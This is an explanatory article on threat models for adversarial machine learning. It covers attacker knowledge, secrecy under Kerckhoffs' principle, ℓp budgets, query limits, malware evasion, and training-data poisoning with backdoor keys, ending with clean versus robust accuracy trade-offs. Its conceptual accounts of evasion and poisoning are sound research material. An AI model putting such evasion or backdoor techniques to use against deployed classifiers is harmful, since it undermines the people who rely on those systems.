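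Both attackers have all the network's weights, so "white-box" could describe either of them. The designers of this defense called an attack by the unaware attacker a "vanilla attack". Guo and colleagues, whose input transformations appeared in the previous section, called much the same attacker "gray-box", Carlini and Wagner use "zero-knowledge", and *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses "black-box". In *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021), however, "zero knowledge" refers to an attacker who knows nothing about the model but may query it, which is close to what most researchers mean by "black-box".

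The 2018 list suits image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels. In spam and malware detection, the attacker may not know which features of a message or program the classifier measures. Biggio and colleagues therefore included the feature representation in their own list, and *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, describes complete knowledge as knowing the training data, the feature space and the classifier. A designer in these fields needs to add the features to the 2018 list. According to *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, an attacker with no knowledge of the features, or of how to alter the input, could not attack.

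### Ranking attackers by what they know

Fenaux and Kerschbaum turn such lists into an ordering. They sort an attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training and the defense, and represent each piece by an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies it on request. One oracle ranks above another if an attacker can efficiently work out the lower one's answers from the higher one's.

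Knowing the weights ranks above seeing the class scores, since anyone with the weights can compute the scores. Seeing the scores ranks above seeing only the top label, since the label is the class with the highest score. Knowing the exact architecture ranks above having a shortlist of candidates. For the defense, knowing the algorithm and its parameters ranks highest, followed by knowing only the algorithm, then having a list of defenses that might be in use.

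Other kinds of knowledge cannot be ranked against each other. An attacker who knows only the architecture cannot tell how the model will label an image, and one who sees only the model's scores cannot tell what its architecture is. An attacker with both knows more than an attacker with only one, but nobody can say in general which is more useful.

The label "black-box" can leave out much of what an attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarial training against several attackers and called three of them black-box. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum, all three knew the training data and the original training procedure, two knew the exact architecture, and two knew the defense in full.

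Details of what the attacker knows can decide whether an attack works. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent attack papers on image classification, narrowed them to 20 and compared results from nine. On undefended ImageNet networks, attackers with the weights succeeded on roughly 96% to 100% of images. One attack reached 93% without weights or queries. Its attacker knew only a shortlist of possible architectures, the training data and the training procedure, and used them to build a substitute model. Adversarial examples made for a substitute often fool the original, which researchers call transfer. Most of the transfer-attack papers compared did not mention that the attacker needed to know the training procedure.

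The evidence for defended networks is weaker. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than people thought, partly because one such attack did about as well against defended CIFAR-10 networks as attacks that used the weights. They give its average success rate as 47.5%, but the five results in their table average 42.5%. The attacks were also tested on different networks. On the one network trained with Mądry's method, the transfer attack succeeded on 21.6% of images, but the network already misclassified 12.9% without any attack. Keeping the weights secret may therefore still help a strong defense, though the comparison does not show by how much.

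### Which secrets a defender may keep

Guo and colleagues accused other defenses of violating Kerckhoffs' principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to robustness claims by assuming that the attacker always knows how the defense works, even in a black-box threat model. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret, because a defender can change a leaked key in moments but may need a whole new system if a secret algorithm leaks.

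A defense may keep something like a key secret. Carlini and colleagues consider such a secret legitimate only if the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it.

Their example of a bad secret is a defense that draws a random vector $v$ once and adds it to the network's output for every input. Suppose that the attacker has the network and can therefore compute its normal output $F(x)$. The system returns $\tilde F(x)=F(x)+v$, and one query is enough to find the secret:

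$$
v=\tilde F(x)-F(x).
$$

If the network's scores for three classes should be 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and the system returns 2.3, 0.1 and −0.8, then $v$ is (0.3, −0.4, 0.2), and the attacker can subtract it from every later answer. The secret passes the replacement test because the defender can draw a new vector at any time, but it fails the extraction test because the attacker can find each new vector with one query. A system that returns only labels would leak the vector more slowly, but the attacker could still look for inputs at which the label flips and use them to work out the differences between the vector's entries.

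Fresh randomness passes both tests. A defense that draws a new value for every input replaces the secret automatically, so any value the attacker recovers is already out of use. The threat model must still assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the values, which for random resizing means the range of sizes and positions.

A defense can keep a legitimate secret and still fail. The random resizing defense kept its draws secret, yet Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero. Carlini and Wagner had more trouble with a detector that switches off random neurons and checks whether the network's outputs agree. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to fool it were about five times as large as those needed for an unprotected network, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken.

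Secret weights fit the two tests less well. Replacing them means training a new model, which can be expensive, and every answer to a query reveals something about them. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who queries the classifier to label new data, then trains a substitute on those labels. Applied strictly, the extraction test would rule out secret weights, but Carlini and colleagues accept black-box threat models, and the 2018 list explicitly provides for them. Designers who keep the weights secret should explain why an attacker could not obtain or approximate them.

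### The attacker who does not know about the defense

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a claim of robustness against attackers who don't know about the defense has almost no value. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying such attackers. They call resistance to them a bare minimum that does not suggest a defense will withstand later attacks.

Results from 2017 show how much a detector's performance can depend on what the attacker knows. The detector by Grosse and colleagues flagged 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the complete model with full knowledge, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average. A similar detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues caught 98% of attacks by unaware attackers and none by informed ones. A third detector, which switches off random neurons, caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10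 when the attacker was unaware of it, but an informed attacker succeeded 98% of the time.

Yet researchers have often cited Carlini and Wagner's paper to support testing against unaware attackers. The paper defines three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, the perfect-knowledge attacker knows it completely, and the limited-knowledge attacker knows how it was trained but lacks the trained detector and its exact training data. According to the 2019 guidelines, the paper included the unaware attacker only to show that some defenses failed completely even against such a weak opponent. A detector that fails against this attacker will also fail against the other two. Six of the ten detectors were already much less effective against the unaware attacker than their designers had believed.

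This reasoning is sound for an attack paper, because beating a defense with less knowledge is a stronger result. A defense paper has to show that its defense withstands attackers with more knowledge, so surviving the weakest attacker adds almost nothing. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers show that an attacker aware of the defense cannot evade it, but it was easy to copy their three definitions without that advice.

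In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner also credited the three-way division to Biggio and colleagues, who describe only two attackers, one with perfect and one with limited knowledge of the classifier. Neither is the zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and colleagues repeated the attribution in the 2019 guidelines. They also report there that Carlini and Wagner regret not making their purpose explicit and discourage others from citing the 2017 paper to support the zero-knowledge setting. Wagner did not co-write the guidelines, but Carlini and colleagues thank him for discussing the content with them.

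The practice continued. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (September 2019) presents the three attackers as categories that detectors should deal with. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) again includes the zero-knowledge attacker among its standard definitions. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* cites Carlini and Biggio for its choice of attackers. It also considers an attacker with perfect knowledge, so the zero-knowledge attacker is harmless as an extra test. The problem arises when a defense paper bases its claim on the zero-knowledge attacker alone.

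A practical objection to the guidelines' position is that many real attackers don't know about the defense, and a company may be glad to stop them. But attackers can read about a published defense, and one whose usual method suddenly fails has a reason to find out why. A company could still report how many uninformed attackers it stopped, as long as it didn't call the result robustness.

### Limits on method, computation and queries

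The designers of random resizing also tested the defense against two attackers who knew about it. One prepared images for a single fixed pattern of size and position, and the other for a small collection of patterns. Both had the same knowledge and differed only in how they searched. Their failures are evidence about those two search methods, but the threat model should leave the choice of method to the attacker.

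Carlini and Wagner's work on the detector that switches off random neurons shows why. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images from their first informed attack. They found that the quantity they were optimizing was poorly suited to the search, and after they replaced it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The attacker's knowledge and goal were the same in both tests. A claim restricted to the first method would have remained true, but users could not have learned from it how the detector would perform against an attacker who kept trying.

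A small limit on the number of search steps also restricts the attacker's method. Carlini and colleagues write that there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. At a budget of 8/255, attacks that use the weights generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but in one case researchers needed a million. The designers of stochastic activation pruning, another of the ICLR 2018 defenses, evaluated it with a single-step attack, and Athalye and colleagues later reduced its accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who takes as long as necessary to find the best attack. Designers should still report how many steps they ran so that readers can judge the evidence, but the claim should not limit the attacker to that number.

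Limits on queries are different because the defender can enforce them. An attacker with a copy of the weights runs the search on their own computer, where the defender can't count the steps. An attacker without the weights has to send inputs to the defender's system, which can count them, charge for them or block the sender. Carlini and colleagues therefore list a limited number of queries as a normal form of black-box access, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum's query oracles track how many queries remain.

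Such a limit is meaningful only if the weights are secret and the system enforces it. The limit should also apply to each attacker rather than each account. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives the example of an attacker who opens an email account behind the spam filter and observes what gets through. Public email providers let almost anyone do this, so an attacker with ten accounts could test 10,000 messages under a limit of 1,000 per account.

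A query limit also means little unless the claim states what each query returns. Attacks that see only the top label need many more queries than attacks that see scores, and black-box attacks can take over 100,000. A model that withstands 1,000 label-only queries may not withstand 1,000 queries that return scores. A query limit also doesn't stop transfer attacks. The attacker who fooled undefended ImageNet networks on 93% of images built a substitute model and never queried the original during the search, so a claim with a query limit still has to hold against an attacker who makes no queries.

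## Stating what the attacker may change

A query limit restricts how the attacker searches. The threat model must also define the perturbation set, which contains the changes the attacker may make. For images, this set usually includes every change that keeps the distance $D$ from the original image within a budget ε. According to Carlini and colleagues, this definition is based on the assumption that a small change leaves the true class the same, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. Whether the assumption holds depends on $D$ and ε.

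### Accuracy at a budget, or distance to an error

Robust accuracy, like the worst-case loss in the 2019 guidelines, requires a fixed budget. The guidelines' alternative measure does not. For each test image, it takes the distance to the nearest input that the model gets wrong,

$$
d(x,y)=\min_{x'\,:\,f(x')\neq y} D(x,x'),
$$

and reports the mean or median over the test set. If the model already mislabels the unaltered image, the distance is zero.

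The two measures are closely related. A test image survives a budget of ε exactly when its nearest error is farther away than ε, so

$$
\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i,y_i)>\varepsilon\big].
$$

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the plot of robust accuracy against perturbation budget the robustness–perturbation curve. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is one point on the curve. The median distance is the budget at which accuracy falls to half, and the mean distance is the area under the curve.

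The ranking of two models can depend on which measure a paper reports. Suppose the smallest perturbation that causes an error has size 0.04 for model A on every test image. For model B, it is 0.02 on 60% of the images and 0.10 on the rest. At a budget of 0.03, A keeps 100% accuracy and B keeps 40%. At 0.05, A drops to zero and B still has 40%. A has the higher median distance (0.04 against 0.02), but B has the higher mean (0.052 against 0.04). A designer who picks the measure after seeing the results could rank either model first.

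Published defenses also change rank as the budget varies. Scionis and colleagues found that varying the ℓ2 budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defenses by at least five positions, and varying the ℓ∞ budget moved all ten of their ImageNet models by at least two. They propose ranking each model by how far its whole accuracy-versus-budget curve falls below the best accuracy that any model in the comparison reaches at each budget. This avoids choosing a single budget, but a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

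A fixed budget suits a designer who knows what a particular attacker can do. An attack without a budget should always succeed eventually, so its success rate is uninformative and distance is the better measure. Carlini and colleagues ask for the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Producing it takes little computation with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, since the evaluator runs the attack once per image and sorts the distances. But an attack may miss the nearest error and find distances that are too large, which, like accuracy under a weak attack, make the model look more robust than it is.

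### What each norm allows on an image

Besides the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, image papers often use the ℓ0 norm (not strictly a norm), which counts how many values changed, regardless of how much. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget can repaint a few pixels completely, as a small sticker would. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can spread the change over the whole picture or concentrate it in one place. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each value, so a small one rules out even a single bright dot.

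The table gives the size of five alterations to a 32×32 color image with values from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | ℓ0 (values changed) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value shifted by 2/255 | 3,072 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| One color value shifted by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One black pixel turned white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A black 4×4 square turned white | 48 | 6.93 | 1 |

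A faint brightness shift across the whole image and a single white dot have almost the same ℓ2 size. The dot is about 32 times as large in ℓ∞, and the shift is about a thousand times as large in ℓ0.

The right norm also depends on the kind of input. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for tasks in which every feature is either 0 or 1. Any change to such a feature has an ℓ∞ size of 1, so an ℓ∞ budget below 1 allows no changes and a budget of 1 allows every possible input.

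### Why a bare number is not a budget

Suppose one CIFAR-10 defense claims robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and another at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Neither claim implies the other, because each budget allows changes that the other excludes. An attacker limited by the ℓ∞ budget can shift every value by 8/255, a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single color value, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

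For an image with $m$ values and a list of changes $\delta$, the two norms satisfy

$$
\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt{m}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty .
$$

A claim in one norm therefore implies a much weaker claim in the other. For an input with 3,072 values, robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.009, or roughly two brightness levels. Robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes of only up to 0.031.

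The factor $\sqrt{m}$ also makes ℓ2 budgets hard to compare across image sizes. A shift of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image but about 12 on a 224×224 color image, though the two look equally faint. Some papers therefore divide the ℓ2 norm by $\sqrt{m}$, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. On this scale, the uniform shift is 0.031 at any image size, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 becomes 0.009.

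Readers need to know how an ℓ2 budget was normalized. The table of ICLR 2018 defenses lists a budget of 0.005 for Defense-GAN, "normalized by number of pixels". An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the normalization divides by 784, the attacker has an ordinary ℓ2 budget of about 3.9, which is 28 times the budget of 0.14 that results if it divides by the square root of 784.

Pixel scale causes similar trouble. The same change measures twice as much on a scale from −1 to 1 as on a scale from 0 to 1. Many programs also standardize images before the network receives them, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an attack that applies a budget of 0.031 after standardization changes the original values by only 0.008, or two brightness levels instead of eight. The 2019 guidelines appear to mix scales in one passage, which pairs a maximum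 distortion of 8/255 with search steps of "1". A step of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale could turn black into white, so the passage presumably means one brightness level.

For an ℓ0 budget, a paper should also say whether the budget counts pixels or color values, since changing one pixel can change three values. A complete statement of the budget includes the norm, any normalization, the pixel scale and the image size.

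### The gray-image limit

Some attack budgets are too large for any defense to withstand. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each is at most 0.5 from the middle of the scale, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image solid gray, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

The attacker can turn every test image into the same gray image, to which the classifier has to give some label $c$. It is then wrong on every test image from any other class. Writing $n_k$ for the number of test images in class $k$, we get

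$$
\mathrm{RA}(f)\;\le\;\frac{n_c}{n}\;\le\;\max_k\frac{n_k}{n}.
$$

Robust accuracy at this budget can't exceed the share of the most common class. That share is exactly 10% on CIFAR-10, whose test classes are equal in size, and about 10% on MNIST. Carlini and colleagues describe the limit as random guessing, which is the same limit when classes are equal in size. If 90% of test images belonged to one class, a model that always predicted that class would keep 90% accuracy at any budget, a correct figure but useless as evidence of robustness.

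A classifier can't escape this limit by labeling the gray image at random, because its expected accuracy is then a weighted average of the class shares, which is no higher than the largest of them. If refusals count as failed attacks, a classifier that can refuse inputs avoids the limit by refusing solid gray images.

Readers can apply the limit without running any attack, and some published claims have exceeded it. A related argument works at smaller budgets. If two test images from different classes differ by at most 0.6 in every value, the image halfway between them is within 0.3 of both. The classifier can give that image only one label, so at a budget of 0.3 it must fail on at least one of the two test images. Carlini and colleagues give a similar check for ℓ2 on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defense can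 credibly claim that attackers typically need a change larger than 9.

These limits are generous, since a claim can satisfy the gray-image limit and still cover images that nobody could classify. People can often read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

### Do ℓp sets describe any real attacker?

A correctly stated budget can still describe an attacker who does not exist. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defenses studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They inferred a standard set of rules from well over fifty recent papers: the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε in some ℓp norm. They then looked for real attackers and sorted them by what limits their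 inputs:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: a person must be unable to tell the altered input from the original.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker starts from a given input and may change anything except its content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine, such as a disguised face that must pass both a camera and the guards.
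- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a payload, as with spam and malware.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, for instance to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

The standard rules are closest to indistinguishable perturbation, the only category for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example. Attackers may prefer subtle changes, but they can use obvious ones if subtle ones fail. Papers often mention an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over would be easier, require no knowledge of machine learning, and work every time.

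Gilmer and colleagues also consider ℓp norms a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in every ℓp norm. A budget large enough to allow the shifted image would also allow many others that look nothing like the original.

They tested the point on the MNIST version of Mądry's adversarial training, which nobody had broken at its claimed ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their first attack changed only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. A person could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Their second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, and typically needed six queries to find a line that caused an error. Neither result counts as a break, because the altered images lie far outside the claimed set. Raising the budget would not have fixed the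 claim, because an ℓp set big enough to include the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

Carlini and colleagues concede much of this a year later. They call the ℓp threat model "highly limited" and accept that robustness within it does not imply robustness to more realistic attackers. They still defend it, saying that its exact definition helps researchers do principled work and that a model that fails against ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

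That last argument works if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ℓp set. The pirate streaming a boxing match can alter each pixel slightly without losing the content, so a filter that fails against small changes also fails against the pirate. The argument is weaker for someone who puts stickers on a road sign, because they can't set each pixel in the car's camera, and it is weaker still for malware.

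The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, and in the first he adds a note that research on small perturbations can be useful basic science with later consequences for security. Gilmer and colleagues direct their criticism at papers that claim a security motive, which they say should either model a realistic attacker or give another reason for studying small changes. The 2019 checklist similarly requires a defense justified by security to realistically model some adversary.

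Gilmer and colleagues offer evidence that progress on ℓp perturbations may not carry over to other problems. They report that Goodfellow and two co-authors originally meant these perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. The best solutions trained directly for the chosen norm and seemed not to generalize to other threat models.

The complaint was still current in 2025, when Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are often unlikely or a company can deal with them more cheaply outside the model. They see value in the "lab" threat model for understanding what models can and cannot do, but ask for separate benchmarks closer to real use.

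### When the set contains another class

An ℓp set can also be wrong if it contains images that belong to another class. Robust accuracy treats the original label as correct throughout the set, so a model that still labels an image a 3 after the attacker has turned it into a 5 is counted as correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that alterations within budgets previously used on MNIST can change which digit people see. For each of 100 test digits, their program looked for a similar training image of a different digit, rotated or shifted it slightly to line the two up, and moved the test digit toward it as far as the budget allowed. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered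 digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Share of digits that became another digit |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels changed on average in successful cases | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They tested the digits altered at 0.4 on a model mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change within this budget. The model gave the original label for 96% of the 100 digits altered by program, but its labels matched those of the human labelers for only 63%. On the handmade digits, its labels matched theirs 12% of the time.

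Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of the defense, although they accept that the proof is correct. The claim still holds, since the model gives the original test labels as often as claimed. The error is in the perturbation set, which requires the model to call some 5s a 3. A designer could have noticed this before training a model by looking at the worst images in the set.

Training for robustness also made models worse at recognizing such changes. Among digits that people relabeled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while Mądry's adversarially trained network never did. These percentages come from a small number of digits, but all the robust models tested did worse than the undefended one. In another test, models trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often.

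A smaller budget avoids the mislabeled 5s but excludes harmless changes that are large. Tramèr and colleagues show that no simple distance solves this problem. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labeled neighbor. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as the classification task.

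The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large changes. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues rely on examples from other work. An ℓ∞ change of 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labelers, yet some defenses were designed for robustness at 32/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is safer because it is well below these figures, but that doesn't prove that every image keeps its class.

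### Measuring change by direction

Newer proposals try to account for the image's meaning when defining the set of allowed changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four changes to a picture of a rose hip all have the same ℓ∞ size, 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger color saturation leave it a picture of a rose hip, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of something else. An ℓ∞ budget cannot exclude that change without also excluding the other three.

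Their alternative, called Projected Displacement, measures how far a change moves the image toward another class. For an image $x$ and a training image $\tilde x$ from a different class, let $u$ be the direction from $x$ to $\tilde x$, scaled to length 1. The size of a change $\delta$ is then

$$
t(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2},
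$$

where $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is the part of the change that points along $u$. If a training image of another class is 20 units away, a change of 10 units straight toward it has size 1. A change of 10 units at a right angle to that direction has size 0 with respect to that image. Random noise hardly points toward any particular image, so it counts as small even when it is strong.

Muthukumar and colleagues compared Projected Displacement with the ℓ∞ norm on 150 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Any ℓ∞ limit that excluded typical class-changing alterations also excluded several harmless corruptions. They could choose a Projected Displacement limit that kept most of the harmless ones and excluded the rest. A measure based on a large neural network that imitates human judgments of similarity did about as well, but other researchers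 have found that such networks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

The comparison used averages, so a limit that separates the two kinds of change overall may still allow a change that alters the class of a particular image. The exact version of the measure also requires knowing the true class of every possible image, the difficulty Tramèr and colleagues identified. The practical version instead uses 50 representative training images per class and a scaling factor of one half, both chosen by rules of thumb. Anyone who makes a claim using this measure has to publish the representative images as well as the budget, because outsiders cannot reconstruct the set of allowed changes without them.

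*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the norm with models of natural variation, such as differences in lighting or weather, and trains networks to withstand the changes these models produce, which need not be small. A designer can then include fog in the threat model, but the robustness claim covers only the kinds of fog that the variation model can generate.

### Programs that must still run

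An attacker can change any pixel in an image and still have a valid image, but changing an arbitrary byte in a program may make it crash. Other edits change what the program does. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) gives the example of replacing a call to write a file with a call to read one. Carlini and colleagues therefore see no need for changes to malware to be small, as long as the altered program keeps its malicious behavior and evades detection. *PhantomCall* (2026) likewise requires the altered file to preserve the original's payload and runtime behavior.

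A malware classifier's input is a list of features computed from a program, such as the permissions an Android app requests. Some researchers attack this list directly, as if it were an image, and limit how many entries may change. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would accept such a limit, since attackers care about the defender's features only when doing so helps them. The altered list may also not correspond to any working program. According to *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), attacks that modify real programs, under all the restrictions this imposes, accurately represent the threat.

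Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, replace the distance and budget with four conditions that a designer can write down:

- Available transformations: which edits the attacker can make, for example only adding code and never removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the program must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so a fixed set of automated tests has to stand in for this condition.
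- Plausibility: whether the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which often requires human judges.
- Robustness to preprocessing: which clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code, the alteration must survive.

The perturbation set around a program then contains every program that the attacker can produce from it with the available edits and that meets the other three conditions. Two researchers can agree on whether an altered program belongs to the set only if they use the same tests, so the tests are part of the claim, just as ε is for images.

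Pierazzi and colleagues applied their conditions to Android malware. They inserted working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, without deleting anything, so that the malicious function survived. In experiments with 170,000 apps, the altered apps evaded both a leading detector and a version hardened against such attacks. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average.

The inserted code also changed features that the attackers had not chosen. A new function call, for instance, needs valid parameters and other code that it depends on, and each may add features. These side effects can make the detector more or less likely to flag the app. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that a cap on the number of changed features is less relevant to attacks on real programs. An attacker who can insert harmless code freely has little reason to keep the number low.

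They also prove that a real program can be attacked only if its feature list can be attacked under matching restrictions. A detector that withstands every feature list an attacker can write down is therefore safe from real programs too. But many of those lists match no program, so a detector that fails may have failed only on impossible inputs. For images, the guidelines instead argue that a model that fails on a small, abstract set of changes will also fail on a larger, realistic one. Malware designers can't use that argument unless they show that working programs can produce the changes in question.

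A numerical limit can still be right when an attacker's circumstances justify it. Gilmer and colleagues exempt a paper on spam detection from their criticism because it gives a realistic reason for its ℓ0 limit.

### The share of training data a poisoner controls

For poisoning attacks, the perturbation set consists of training sets instead of single inputs. Raff and colleagues distinguish attacks that make the whole model inaccurate from attacks that plant a backdoor, which lets the attacker control the model by including a special key in an input.

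The natural budget is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. For a clean training set $T$ with $N$ examples and a share $\alpha$, the set is

$$
S_\alpha(T)=\{T' : T' \text{ differs from } T \text{ in at most } \alpha N \text{ examples}\}.
$$

This resembles an ℓ0 budget, except that it counts whole examples instead of pixels. Claiming robustness to poisoning then means claiming that a model trained on any $T'$ in the set keeps at least a stated accuracy on clean test inputs.

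A poisoning claim should specify more than the percentage of training data the attacker controls. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1% is 500 images. If the attacker may put all 500 into one class, they make up a tenth of that class's 5,000 images. The claim should also specify whether the attacker adds examples or replaces honest ones, whether the attacker may choose the labels, and whether the poisoned images have to look normal to a person checking them. A claim about backdoors needs a second perturbation set for test inputs, since the attacker also has to insert the key there.

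Poisoning has a limit similar to the gray-image limit. If the attacker may add as many examples as the designer collected, no learning algorithm without other information can guarantee more than 50% accuracy on a two-class task. The attacker can copy every honest example and swap its label. The combined data would be the same if the swapped labels had been the honest ones, so the algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart, and any accuracy above 50% in one means accuracy below 50% in the other.

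A fixed share makes sense when the designer collects the data once. It fits less well when a system keeps learning from its users, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016, when Twitter users taught it to produce racist messages. For such a system, the threat model has to limit how much of the incoming data an attacker can supply in a given period, and the designer needs a way to enforce that limit.

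## Reporting clean accuracy next to robust accuracy

A threat model defines which attackers a claim covers. A paper must also report the model's accuracy against those attackers (robust accuracy) and its accuracy when nobody attacks (clean accuracy). Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 10%, while model B has 85% and 60%. B is correct six times as often as A under attack, but it makes three times as many mistakes on ordinary inputs. A paper that reports only robust accuracy leaves out the second difference.

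### How many inputs are under attack?

Suppose attackers alter a share $p$ of the inputs and always find a permitted change that works if one exists. The two models then have expected accuracies of

$$
0.95(1-p)+0.10\,p \quad\text{for A},\qquad 0.85(1-p)+0.60\,p \quad\text{for B}.
$$

If attackers alter a fraction $p$ of inputs, B is more accurate overall than A when $0.50\,p > 0.10(1-p)$, or $p > 1/6$. If they alter only 1% of inputs, A is right about 94% of the time and B about 85%.

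This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the more robust model is the better choice above

$$
p^{*}=\frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c+k\,\Delta_r},
$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the clean accuracy it gives up and $\Delta_r$ the robust accuracy it gains. With $k=10$, B is already better when attackers alter one input in 50. Carlini and colleagues make the same point without the formula. Where attacks are unlikely and their consequences mild, they write, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

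Designers rarely know $p$, and it differs between users of the same model. Attackers constantly target spam filters, but they may never target a program that sorts holiday photographs. The share can also change after deployment, because people have a reason to attack a model that is easy to fool. A paper that reports both accuracies lets readers use their own estimates of $p$.

### Evidence for a trade-off

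RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, though it accepts only certain kinds of defense. In early April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 included a normally trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry's adversarial training had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, had 84.92% and 53.08% at the slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

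TRADES trains with two penalties, one for wrong answers on clean images and one for answers that change within the perturbation set, and a weight β sets the balance between them. Compared with Mądry's version on the same network architecture, its clean accuracy is about two points lower and its robust accuracy is nine points higher. By the formula above with $k=1$, TRADES is the better choice if attackers alter more than about a fifth of the inputs.

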